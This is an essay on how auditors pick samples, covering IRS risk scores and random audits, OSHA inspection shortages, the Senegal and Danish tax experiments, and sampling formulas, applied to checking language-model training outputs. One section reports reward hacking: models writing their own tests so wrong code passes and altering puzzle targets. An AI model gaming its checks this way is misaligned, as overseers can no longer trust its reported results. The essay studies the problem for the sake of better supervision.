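# Checking a sample: lessons from tax audits, accounting, factory inspection and radiology for supervising AI training

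## The problem of too few inspectors

An audit is a careful and costly check of one item, and the people who order it treat the result as settling whether the item is faulty. The item can be a tax return, an account balance, a machined part, a breast scan or a language model's answer. Institutions usually have too many items for their qualified staff to examine, and the faults are often hard to see, such as unreported income, a hairline crack or a faint shadow on a film. They therefore need a selection rule for deciding which items to audit, and they need to know how much they can conclude about the items that nobody examined.

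The United States has far too few workplace safety inspectors to visit every workplace regularly. Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026), citing a report by the Labor Department's inspector general, put the number of inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that enforces safety rules at work, at 846 in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025. The inspector general's report, which the magazine Safety+Health quotes, also gives the agency's forecast for 2026 of about 1,720 federal and state inspectors for 144 million workers, or one for every 84,000. The union federation AFL-CIO, a critic of the cuts, calculates that at current staffing each workplace could get one inspection every 191 years, as Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* relates. Visiting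 workplaces in strict turn would be impractical at that pace, so the agency has to choose which ones to inspect.

Tax agencies are in the same position. Khwaja, Awasthi and Loeprick write in *Risk-Based Tax Audits*, a World Bank book, that checking every taxpayer is neither desirable nor feasible. The first objection matters as much as the second, because an audit takes up honest taxpayers' time and worries them. Around 85% of tax administrations tell the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that they have a formal strategy for managing the risk of non-compliance. In practice, this means they look hardest where they expect to find non-compliance.

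### What an audit is for

If the aim is to find faults, it makes sense to look hardest where they are likely. Audits can also help to measure how common faults are among all items, and they can deter people from committing faults, even in items nobody audits, because people know that an audit is possible. A single audit may serve all three purposes, but the best rule for choosing what to audit differs for each, as a small invented example shows.

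An inspector in a town with 100 workshops has time for ten visits. Twenty workshops are old, and half of them have a machine with a defective guard. The other eighty are new, and one in twenty of them has the same defect, so the town has 10 + 4 = 14 defective workshops. To get the most guards repaired, the inspector should visit ten of the old workshops, where she will find five defects on average. These visits are targeted audits, in which a score, a threshold or a judgement has marked the items as risky. If she instead drew ten names from a hat, she would be making random audits, in which every workshop has a known audit probability (here 10%), and she would find 1.4 defects on average.

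Choosing workshops at random is better for measuring the defect rate than visiting only old ones. Ten visits to old workshops would lead the inspector to estimate that half the town's workshops are defective, when the true figure is 14%. She can't correct that estimate from her results because she hasn't visited any new workshops. Random selection gives 14% on average, though with only ten visits a single estimate will typically be off by about ten percentage points.

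Owners will also react to how the inspector chooses her visits. Suppose that a repair costs 100 and the fine for a defective guard is 2,000. An owner who thinks only of money will repair the guard if the chance of a visit is above 5%. If the inspector always visits the same ten old workshops, the other 90 owners have no financial reason to repair their guards. If she instead picks six of her ten visits at random from the whole town, every owner faces at least a 6% chance of a visit and an expected fine of at least 120 for a defective guard, so repairing it is cheaper. She still has four visits left for the old workshops. Deterrence therefore doesn't require equal chances, as long as every owner's chance is high enough to make repair the cheaper choice.

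The conflict between finding faults and measuring them also appears in real data. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the US Internal Revenue Service on tax returns from 2006 to 2014 that the agency had chosen at random and examined almost line by line. Because they knew the outcome of every audit, they could test different selection rules on the same data, with 600 audits a year. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, a measure broadly similar to the agency's own risk scores, recovered $43.6 million over the period, against $12.7 million for random selection. Of the randomly selected audits, 53.1% led to an adjustment of less than $200, compared with 36.5% of the audits selected by predicted underpayment. But the estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4% when the riskiest returns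 were chosen and by only 1.5% under random selection. The riskiest-first estimate varied less from run to run than the random one, but its error was a consistent bias that running the same rule again would reproduce.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on the uncertain threat of being checked, run with the police of Rajasthan, India, where sobriety checks had been almost unknown. Police chiefs ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations held every checkpoint at the best place, others rotated among all three on random days, and a control group held none. Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The introduction to the 2024 version gives the same percentages for all stations with checkpoints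 combined and attributes most of the effect to the rotating ones, so the exact effect of rotation is less certain than its advantage over fixed checkpoints. The number of drunk drivers caught per night held steady with rotation but fell over time at the fixed places. An officer at a fixed checkpoint might have taken that fall for success, even though fixed checkpoints did not significantly reduce accidents across the whole area.

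Unpredictable checks may not always be best. The advantage of rotating checkpoints depends on how fast drivers learn where the police are and whether they have another road to take. In Rajasthan, drivers started with almost no idea of how intensively the police would check, and they learned quickly. When Banerjee and colleagues simulated drivers who had correct beliefs from the start, the best campaign lasted only 20 days and put 90% of checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road. The choice between concentrating checks and spreading them therefore depends partly on what the people being inspected already believe. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats such situations as a game between an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who can manipulate the data to hide a violation. The inspector can also lead, by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The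 checks can still be a surprise, because the inspector in the town can publish the 6% without revealing the names.

### Misses and false alarms

So far we have assumed that every audit gives the right answer. Real inspectors sometimes pass a bad item (a miss) or reject a good one (a false alarm). The two errors harm different people. After a miss, the customer gets a cracked part or the patient goes home with a tumour. After a false alarm, the factory scraps a sound part or a healthy patient returns for more tests.

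Neither error is rare. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, a 2017 panel paper by See, Drury and colleagues, puts typical error rates at 20% to 30%, a figure that goes back to research from the 1970s. The rate falls to about one in a thousand only for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Misses are much more frequent than false alarms. For one method of finding surface defects, which people who handle nuclear weapon components also use, the paper reports a detection rate of around 50%. Inspectors miss defects when they are hurried and start to see defects that are not there when they have too much time. Hiring better inspectors is also hard. In studies of more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners, no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the differences in accuracy.

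Sampling can lead an inspector to pass a bad batch even if she makes no mistakes on the parts she checks, because those parts may happen to be good. Manufacturers describe this risk with an operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of accepting a batch against its true fault rate.

### How many audits it takes to find one fault

The smallest thing one can ask of a sample is that it should contain at least one fault if faults are there. The number of random audits this takes follows from a short calculation. Let a share *p* of all items be faulty. One randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, all *n* items are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the probability of finding at least one fault is

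*d* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The US food safety inspectorate prints this formula, with other letters, in FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). To get the number of audits for a desired *d*, move the terms around to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *d* and take logarithms:

*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

If 5% of items are faulty, 99% certainty of finding at least one takes *n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.95 = 89.8, or 90 audits. If 0.1% are faulty, 95% certainty takes *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, or about 3,000 audits. When the share of faulty items, *p*, is small, the denominator is close to −*p*. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, 95% certainty takes about 3/*p* audits, so a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many.

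An inspector who misses some faults has to check more items. If she overlooks a share *m* of the faulty items she checks, she notices faults at the rate *p*(1 − *m*), which replaces *p* in the formula. The last column below assumes that she overlooks a quarter of them, which is in the middle of the range that See and colleagues give.

| Share of items that are faulty | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Audits for a 95% chance if the inspector misses a quarter of faults |
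|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 79 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 398 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,993 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 39,942 |

The formula assumes a population so large that removing a few items does not change it. In a small batch, the inspector needs fewer checks, because each sound item she sets aside makes the remaining items more likely to be faulty. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007) derived a simple bound for this case, meant for election officials to compute on a pocket calculator. If 5 items in a batch of 100 are faulty, 59 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, compared with the 90 audits required by the formula above.

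Audits often find no faults, and the same formula then limits what the auditor may claim. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes audits in which this is the expected result, because the auditor presumes that an inventory is in order and a defect in the sample is unusual. After ninety clean audits, some items may still be faulty, but if 5% or more were, there would have been at most a 1% chance of all ninety audits coming back clean.

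Random audits often miss rare faults. If one item in a thousand is faulty, an institution that does 300 random audits will find nothing about three times out of four. If it does 3,000, it will find three faults on average, and in a population of a million items about 997 others will remain. Enough random audits can put an upper limit on the rate of a rare fault, but they are a poor way of removing it. Targeting can help a great deal if the institution has a good idea where to look. If a warning sign picks out a group in which 2% of items are faulty, 149 random audits within that group give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the same chance as 3,000 across the whole population. But the auditor never checks the items without the warning sign, so she won't learn whether the sign misses faults among them.

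### Supervising the training of a language model

A language model is a program that generates text, including computer code. In part of its training, the model writes several answers to each task, each answer gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Even small experiments produce thousands of answers. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a modest model for 40 steps, with 16 answers to each of 16 programming problems at every step, or 10,240 answers in total. Experts can read only a few of them, so the scores come from an automatic test, such as running the code on some examples, or from a reward model, a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement. This kind of scoring is a weak check, which developers can run on every output. A strong check, such as a much fuller set of tests or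 an expert's careful reading, is more reliable but takes too much computing or expert time to use on more than a few outputs. Inspectors would call the strong check an audit.

Training strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not it is good work. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at the task the score was meant to measure. In one of Li and colleagues' settings, the model could write its own test function, which the grader then ran, so that a wrong program passed. In another, an arithmetic puzzle, it replaced the target number with one that its expression happened to reach. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that reward models can be hacked too, since a model in training can learn what the reward model, or the human evaluators behind it, will score highly. Wrong answers also get through without such tricks. *Auditing Reward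 Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked at 873 attempted software repairs from a coding model's training data and found that 19.4% had passed their tests although the repaired program behaved differently from the correct one on a case described in the bug report. Unlike a bad part missed in a factory, a bad answer missed in training makes further bad answers more likely, so the share *p* in the formula can rise while the inspector is still counting. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that had discovered how to supply its own test went on to do so in up to 49.8% of its answers when nothing held it back.

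## How the US tax agency chooses returns: risk scores and random research audits

Americans filed about 148 million individual income tax returns for tax year 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, picked 780,627 of them, or about one in 190, for targeted audits, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which used the agency's own records. Random audits made up only about 2% of all audits for that year, but the IRS relies on them to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to build the risk score behind many of its targeted audits.

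### From filing to examination

A return first goes through automatic checks. Employers, banks and other third parties report to the IRS what they paid each taxpayer, and computers compare these reports with the return. If the figures disagree or the arithmetic is wrong, the agency can correct the return or write to the taxpayer without opening an audit. It also writes to some taxpayers who have claimed the same child as someone else. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS therefore never audits many of the returns with the clearest evidence of an error.

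Matching works much better for wages than for cash income. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the IRS's estimates for 2014 to 2016. Taxpayers misreported about 1% of income when a third party reported it in full to the IRS and withheld tax. They misreported 6% with full reporting but no withholding, 15% with some reporting, and 55% with little or no reporting, as with the earnings of many self-employed plumbers.

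For returns that pass the automatic checks, the IRS calculates a risk score, the discriminant function or DIF. The formula is secret, since a taxpayer who knew it could adjust a return to score low. Henderson and colleagues describe it as a modified form of linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method for telling two groups apart. In the textbook version, an analyst takes returns that examiners have already checked and divides them into those that needed a large correction and those that did not. Let **x** be the list of numbers on a return, **μ**₁ and **μ**₀ the average lists in the corrected and uncorrected groups, and Σ the matrix that describes how the numbers vary together within the groups. The score is

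score = **w**ᵀ**x**, with **w** = Σ⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀).

Roughly, an entry gets a large weight if it differs much more between the two groups than among returns within each group. High travel costs would raise the score if they were common on corrected returns and rare on the others. The IRS also builds other measures and policy objectives into its version.

A high score makes an audit more likely, but in programmes that rank returns by their total likely errors, examiners still read the selected returns and decide which items look most worth pursuing. The IRS calls this step classification.

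The agency uses a different method to choose most of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns it audits. The EITC is a payment to working people on low and middle incomes, and about 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014. A programme called the Dependent Database applies fixed rules and risk scores to these returns and to other records, such as child custody decisions. It selected about three quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014, and no examiner reviewed its selections.

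In about 70% of audits in recent years, the IRS asked by post for proof of a few items. The rest involved a meeting, in person or online. If a taxpayer doesn't reply to a letter in time, the agency generally disallows the claim. About two thirds of EITC audits start before the IRS has paid the refund, so the taxpayer has to wait for the money until the audit ends. Taxpayers who disagree with the result can appeal within the agency or go to court.

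### Why the score needs random audits

The IRS builds the score from random audits, even though it has far more targeted ones. It chose the targeted returns because they looked risky, so it would learn nothing from them about the rest.

Targeted audits can also mislead about the kinds of return the agency does check. Suppose examiners audit returns with large charity deductions only when the taxpayer has not attached a receipt. They will find that most of the large deductions they audit are false. If a score is fitted to these audits and includes the size of the deduction but not the receipt, it will be high for honest donors too. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the right answer, or label, is available only for cases that somebody chose to check. The IRS avoids it by fitting DIF to random audits alone. It also leaves targeted audits out of its estimate of individual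 misreporting.

The IRS began random research audits in the 1960s, under the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. In a typical round, examiners checked every line of about 50,000 returns. The last round covered returns for 1988. The IRS planned a much larger one for 1994 returns but dropped it after budget cuts and complaints about the burden on taxpayers. For years afterward, it had to keep scoring returns with ageing data. The program's successor, the National Research Program (NRP), started with returns for 2001. The sample sizes below come from GAO.

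| Tax year | Approximate NRP sample | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First sample |
| 2006 | 12,800 | Estimates now pool three years |
| 2007–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | Little |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only cases needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | New design, fewer examiners |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half chosen by the old method, half with machine learning |
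| 2020 | 1,500 | Machine learning only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 random, 2,500 chosen for a likely large correction |

### How the IRS draws the sample

In July 2022 a news report raised doubts about whether the NRP draws for 2017 and 2019 had been random. The inspector general who oversees the IRS (TIGTA) investigated, and its *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) describes the selection procedure in detail.

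The IRS sorts all returns into 88 groups, or strata, by features such as reported income and business activity. It sets each return's chance of selection by dividing the number of returns it wants from that stratum by the number it expects to receive. In 2017 it wanted 1,118 of an expected 65.6 million returns from the largest stratum in the report, a chance of 1 in 58,692. In a much smaller stratum it wanted 337 of 46,630, or 1 in 138. People with high incomes are more likely to be selected, partly because there are fewer of them and partly because the agency takes a special interest in them.

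Before the filing season, a contractor enters a starting number, the seed, into a program that generates 200 million random numbers between 0 and 1. The same seed always produces the same list. Each week the computer sorts the new returns by taxpayer number and gives each one the next number on the list. The IRS selects a return if its random number is no larger than the sampling rate for its stratum. In TIGTA's example, a return in the 1-in-138 stratum gets 0.00085, which is below the stratum's rate of 0.00723, so the taxpayer faces an audit.

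Unequal chances do no harm as long as the agency knows them. Let *yᵢ* be the correction on return *i*, *pᵢ* its audit probability and *N* the number of returns filed. An unbiased estimate of the average correction over all returns, including the ones that nobody audited, is

(1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*pᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the audited returns. Return *i* adds *yᵢ*/*pᵢ* to the sum with probability *pᵢ* and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly *yᵢ*. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. At the 2017 rates, a $1,000 error in the largest stratum would add $58.7 million to the estimated national total, and the same error in the small stratum would add $138,000. The method breaks down for returns with no chance of selection, and the NRP plan gives every filed return some chance.

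TIGTA concluded that the original draws were random. A second contractor reran the programs with the original seeds and got the same returns for every week repeated. The contractor also found a programming error that had gone unnoticed since 2010. For most returns, the computer had jumped back to an earlier place in the list of random numbers and reused some of them. Reuse doesn't change any one return's chance of selection, but returns that share a number are no longer selected independently.

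The inspector general was less satisfied with how the IRS then reduced the samples. The IRS didn't have enough examiners for all the returns it had drawn, so it cut the 2017 sample from 11,581 returns to 4,000 and the 2019 sample from 10,954 to 4,000. Officials did not write down the new seeds for these second draws beforehand, so someone could have tried several and kept the one with a convenient result. If every 2019 return had the same chance of staying in, that chance was about 37%, and a person who wanted to keep one particular taxpayer would have needed fewer than three seeds on average. TIGTA found no misconduct, though it was still looking into how officials had chosen the seeds. IRS researchers suggested picking future seeds in front of outside witnesses.

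### What random audits find and what examiners miss

The NRP's main public product is the estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. For 2014 to 2016 the IRS put it at $496 billion a year out of $3.3 trillion owed. Underreported individual income tax made up $278 billion of this. GAO found from the audits that, on average over 2014 and 2015, about 65% of sole proprietors underreported their business income, by a mean of about $13,500, while 28% reported it correctly and the rest reported too much. Of the 1.9 million taxpayers who reported losses or no income, about 37% actually had income.

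The $278 billion includes an allowance for what examiners missed. Their audits pointed to $145 billion, and the IRS nearly doubled that figure using detection controlled estimation, a method that compares examiners who have checked similar returns. If the best examiner finds $10,000 on a certain kind of return and another finds $5,000, the agency treats the second as having missed half. It estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found on every return and raises the total accordingly. For sole proprietors, the adjustment increases the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

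This correction can be wrong in either direction. If even the best examiner misses a certain trick, the estimate stays too low, and if the examiner who reports the most is simply wrong, it comes out too high. The IRS can't check by repeating audits, because it isn't allowed to audit the same taxpayer twice. In a pilot that GAO describes, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and ordinary NRP examiners looked at the same returns, all with incomes above $30 million, and generally identified different problems. The audits and the adjustment may therefore both miss a good deal of evasion by the wealthiest taxpayers. Random selection prevents bias in the choice of returns, but it doesn't correct errors in the audits themselves.

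### The burden on honest taxpayers

Random audits often select people who have done nothing wrong. Critics have long objected to this, including the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky, who wrote a 2008 article on compensating audited taxpayers (cited by Henderson and colleagues). NRP audits are also unusually thorough. In Henderson and colleagues' data, a little over half of them led to almost no correction, which would be about 7,000 people a year at 14,000 audits a year.

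The usual reply is that random audits fall on few people, about one in 20,000 of those who file, and spare others from being audited. A better score sends fewer examiners to honest taxpayers, and the IRS can't keep the score up to date without fresh random audits. That seems to me to justify the number of random audits, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, since a few thousand people are audited to produce information that benefits everyone. Compensating them would address the complaint directly. Another answer is to run fewer random audits and get some of the same information from targeted ones.

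### Earning and measuring with the same audits

Henderson and colleagues tried to do this by treating the choice of returns as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces many machines with unknown payouts, and with every pull she earns money and learns something about that machine. Here each return is a machine and the payout is the correction after an audit. The agency can audit each return only once, but it can learn from similar returns. Henderson and colleagues also required the agency to estimate the average correction over all returns at the end of every year.

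Henderson and colleagues simulated a program that chose 600 returns a year from about 10,000 past NRP audits and received the results a year later. It made predictions from 500 items on each return, using a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The first two years' choices were random, to provide training data. The researchers ran every selection rule on 20 different subsets of the data.

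The simplest compromise is to choose most returns by predicted correction and about a tenth at random. Their own proposal, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. Predict the correction for every return.
2. Turn the predictions into weights that rise with predicted risk. One setting controls how steeply they rise.
3. Sort the returns into groups with similar weights, and give each group a chance in proportion to its average weight.
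4. Draw a group by these chances, then draw a return from it at random, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Since every choice has a known probability, the Horvitz–Thompson formula gives an unbiased estimate, even though most audits go to risky returns.

| Rule | Revenue over the period | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that changed less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
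| Riskiest first | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Riskiest first, with a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, smaller spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The revenue figures for the last four rules are too close to tell apart statistically. Adaptive bins therefore remove the bias with little or no loss of revenue, but their estimates vary much more from run to run. With a spread of 24.5%, a single year's estimate could easily be a quarter too high or too low. More audits would reduce the spread. An agency that has to publish one figure a year might still reasonably prefer an estimate with a small, stable bias, although Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public purposes.

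The simulation treats the NRP sample as the whole population, takes the examiners' findings as correct, and ignores any effect of audits on how honestly people file. Choosing the riskiest returns also worked better than expected, perhaps because the predictions were inaccurate enough that some low-risk returns were audited by accident. Henderson and colleagues warn that this might not happen in a larger population.

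The IRS has made a similar change to the NRP. According to GAO, its new method first scores all returns with machine learning models. It then draws about 1,500 at random from groups based on how useful the returns might be for improving the models, and selects another 2,500 that are likely to need large corrections. The new sample is smaller, so IRS officials expect the tax gap estimate to become less certain. It includes fewer than 500 EITC returns a year, down from more than 2,500. The agency dropped the old method after 2019, before comparing the two methods' results, and in 2024 it still had no written plan for judging whether the new one worked.

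### What the score predicts, and who gets audited

A risk score can accurately predict the wrong thing. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not know taxpayers' race.

The agency doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. They then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways, by weighting each return by that probability and by fitting a straight line of audits against it. A comparison of about 2.5 million returns with North Carolina voter records, where people state their race, suggested that the first method gives too low a figure and the second too high a figure. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The version published in the *Quarterly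 Journal of Economics* in 2025 gives the same range of ratios.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most others, but that explains only part of the gap. Among EITC claimants alone, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other taxpayers. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and received 43% of the audits. Black claimants did not owe more, either. In every tenth of claimants, ranked by how much tax they had underreported, the IRS audited Black claimants more often.

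To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues built their own selection rules and tested them on 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They needed random audits to know what the IRS would have found on returns it never chose. The main cause was the quantity the agency tries to predict. In its largest EITC programme, the agency looks for credits that people should not have received, rather than all the tax they failed to pay.

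In an invented example, one woman hides most of her business income, which gets her a $3,000 credit she isn't entitled to and saves her $7,000 in other taxes. Another woman claims a nephew who did not live with her for long enough and receives $4,000 too much in credits. A score based on wrongly claimed credits ranks the second woman higher, while a score based on total unpaid tax ranks the first higher, at $10,000 to $4,000. In the real data, the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black, and Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on which children count. When Elzayn and colleagues selected EITC returns by total unpaid tax, the audit rate for Black claimants fell below the rate for others, and the audits found more money.

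That change would make each audit more expensive, because business income takes longer to check than a child's address. How the agency makes its predictions also seems to matter, though secrecy rules kept Elzayn and colleagues from publicly examining the real model. They also found in their working paper that choosing audits to minimise the share that change nothing tends to raise the audit rate for Black taxpayers. Such a rule ranks a small but nearly certain error above a large but less certain one. It can concentrate audits on poor families with complicated households, even though it seems kind to honest taxpayers.

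The IRS broadly accepted the finding. Daniel Werfel, its commissioner at the time, told the Senate in May 2023 that the agency's own early research suggested the same thing. Later that year he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce audits by mail of the EITC and similar credits.

### An algorithm against inspectors in Senegal

The American studies compare formulas with each other, but *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares a formula with tax inspectors in Senegal, who normally choose which firms to audit at their own discretion. For the study, inspectors selected half of the country's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half.

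The inspectors chose audits better than the algorithm did. They were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than their own, and the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion. The algorithm's audits also brought in less money relative to their cost and did not reduce corruption. A more advanced machine learning model would have raised the detected evasion only moderately. Bachas and colleagues attribute these results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. For example, an inspector may know that a firm has just opened a second warehouse that doesn't appear in the tax records.

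The size of the inspectors' advantage is uncertain because it differs between versions of the study. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021) found that both methods uncovered equal rates of evasion and that the inspectors collected more in fines because they chose larger firms. An abstract by Brockmeyer reports similar amounts of evasion for both methods, but says the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. In the version circulated by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Bachas and colleagues put the algorithm's shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. The replication files published through the World Bank in January 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), give 47% again. The versions that report whether audits were carried out agree that inspectors were less likely to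 carry out the algorithm's, which is a practical problem for any selection rule that depends on people to act on it.

In another experiment in Senegal, officials did worse than an algorithm at deciding who should pay property tax. The World Bank's *Adopting an algorithm improves tax equity* describes the setting, the country's first digital property tax census. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) attributes the result to how little the officials knew rather than to collusion with owners. Inspectors may well beat a simple score when they know their firms, but officials judging unfamiliar houses may not.

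### Fewer examiners and more models

The IRS is relying more on algorithms while it loses the people who carry out audits. Mondaq's *IRS Artificial Intelligence and Tax Audit Risk* puts its workforce at over 100,000 at the end of 2024 and about 75,000 by mid-2025. As staff numbers grew and then fell, the agency's list of AI applications went from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, including 18 that were in operation. Most of them give a return a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official then decides whether to go ahead.

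The research division that runs the NRP lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff, between January and May 2025. One official told GAO that the agency might not use a finished model for ranking returns because there might be nobody left to do the audits. The 2014 audit rate was about one return in 190, and officials expect fewer audits as enforcement staff shrink.

TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) proposes that the agency make more use of audit results in its selection models. Targeted audits can improve these models if they supplement random ones. Henderson and colleagues got better predictions when they added audits that were not random. But both kinds are becoming scarcer. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer audits they may not have enough data to retrain their models when a new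 tax law changes how people file. The models would then get worse at finding unpaid tax, and more of the remaining audits would go to people who had paid what they owed.

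## Does the threat of an audit make people comply? The Danish experiment and its successors

The IRS left more than 99% of individual returns for tax year 2014 unaudited. Audits could have made those filers more honest only by deterring them from cheating. Economists have had a formal theory of this deterrence since around 1970. Its simplest form predicts far more cheating than tax agencies find, and a large experiment in Denmark explains much of the difference.

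### Why the basic model predicts too much cheating

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating a crime as a gamble, which a person takes if the expected gain is larger than the expected punishment. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to income tax in 1972. Suppose a taxpayer owes $1 on some income and considers leaving that income off her return. Let *p* be the audit probability and *f* the fine as a share of the tax evaded, and assume for now that an audit always uncovers the income. If no audit comes, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, she is $1 better off than if she had been honest. If one comes, she pays the dollar she owed anyway plus the fine, so she is worse off by *f*. Her expected gain is

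(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *f* = 1 − *p*(1 + *f*).

A risk-neutral taxpayer, who cares only about the average result, hides the income whenever *p*(1 + *f*) is below 1.

With an audit probability of 1% and a fine of 75% of the tax evaded, *p*(1 + *f*) is 0.0175, so evading $100 of tax gains the taxpayer $98.25 on average. The same calculation applies to every dollar, so she should report no income. To make evasion unprofitable, the agency would have to audit about 57% of returns or, if it kept auditing 1%, set the fine at 99 times the tax evaded.

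People who dislike risk would hide less than this, but simulations with realistic audit rates and fines still predict much less compliance than developed countries have, as Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) write in the working paper *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. In laboratory games, players, mostly students, earn income, report it and face a risk of audit. They report more when audits are more likely or fines are larger, but at realistic levels of both, the effect is small and the players evade more than real taxpayers do.

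Many researchers concluded that guilt, patriotism or social norms keep taxpayers honest. Another possibility is that most people have little opportunity to cheat. When an employer reports a worker's wages, computer matching catches any she leaves off her tax return, so her chance of getting caught is close to 100% even if the audit rate is 1%.

### The experiment in Denmark

The Danish tax agency, SKAT, tested these explanations in 2007 and 2008 on 42,784 people, of whom 17,764 were self-employed and the rest were employees, pensioners or unemployed. SKAT receives most of the reports from employers, banks and pension funds by the end of January. It uses them to fill in each person's return, which it sends out in mid-March. Taxpayers can change their returns until 1 May, and if they do nothing, the pre-filled version counts. A computer then flags returns by fixed rules, and an examiner decides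 which of those to audit. SKAT audits 4.2% of filers this way and rarely imposes fines, because honest mistakes are hard to tell from fraud.

SKAT divided the participants at random into two halves. It checked every item on one half's returns for 2006 and did not audit the other half, even where the computer would normally have triggered an audit. Participants didn't know about the audits when they filed, and SKAT didn't tell them afterward that they had been part of a study. The work took 21% of the agency's audit resources for the year. Because some people had died or left the country, examiners audited 98.7% of the employees and 92% of the self-employed in the half chosen for audit.

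The next spring, about a month before the filing deadline, SKAT wrote to employees from both halves. A random third received a letter saying that SKAT would certainly audit their new return. Another third received a letter saying that SKAT would audit half of their group, and the last third got no letter. The letters also reminded people that they could still change their returns. SKAT could not include the self-employed in this second stage.

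### What the examiners found

The percentages here come from the working paper. The version published a year later in *Econometrica* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) revises some figures but still shows evasion close to zero on income that third parties report and substantial evasion on the rest.

The examiners' corrections totaled only 1.8% of net income. Third parties had reported about 95% of that income. The remaining 5%, which taxpayers reported themselves, accounted for 87% of the evasion the examiners detected, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010).

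| Type of income | Share evaded if a third party reports it | Share evaded if only the taxpayer reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 0.3% | 36.9% |
| All positive items, such as wages and dividends | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

The usually quoted figure of 36.9% may exaggerate evasion, because it is a share of self-reported net income, which is small once deductions and losses have cancelled most of the positive entries. The 15.8% figure better reflects how much people hid of the income they had to declare themselves. Both figures leave out any evasion the examiners missed, which was probably a lot for cash income.

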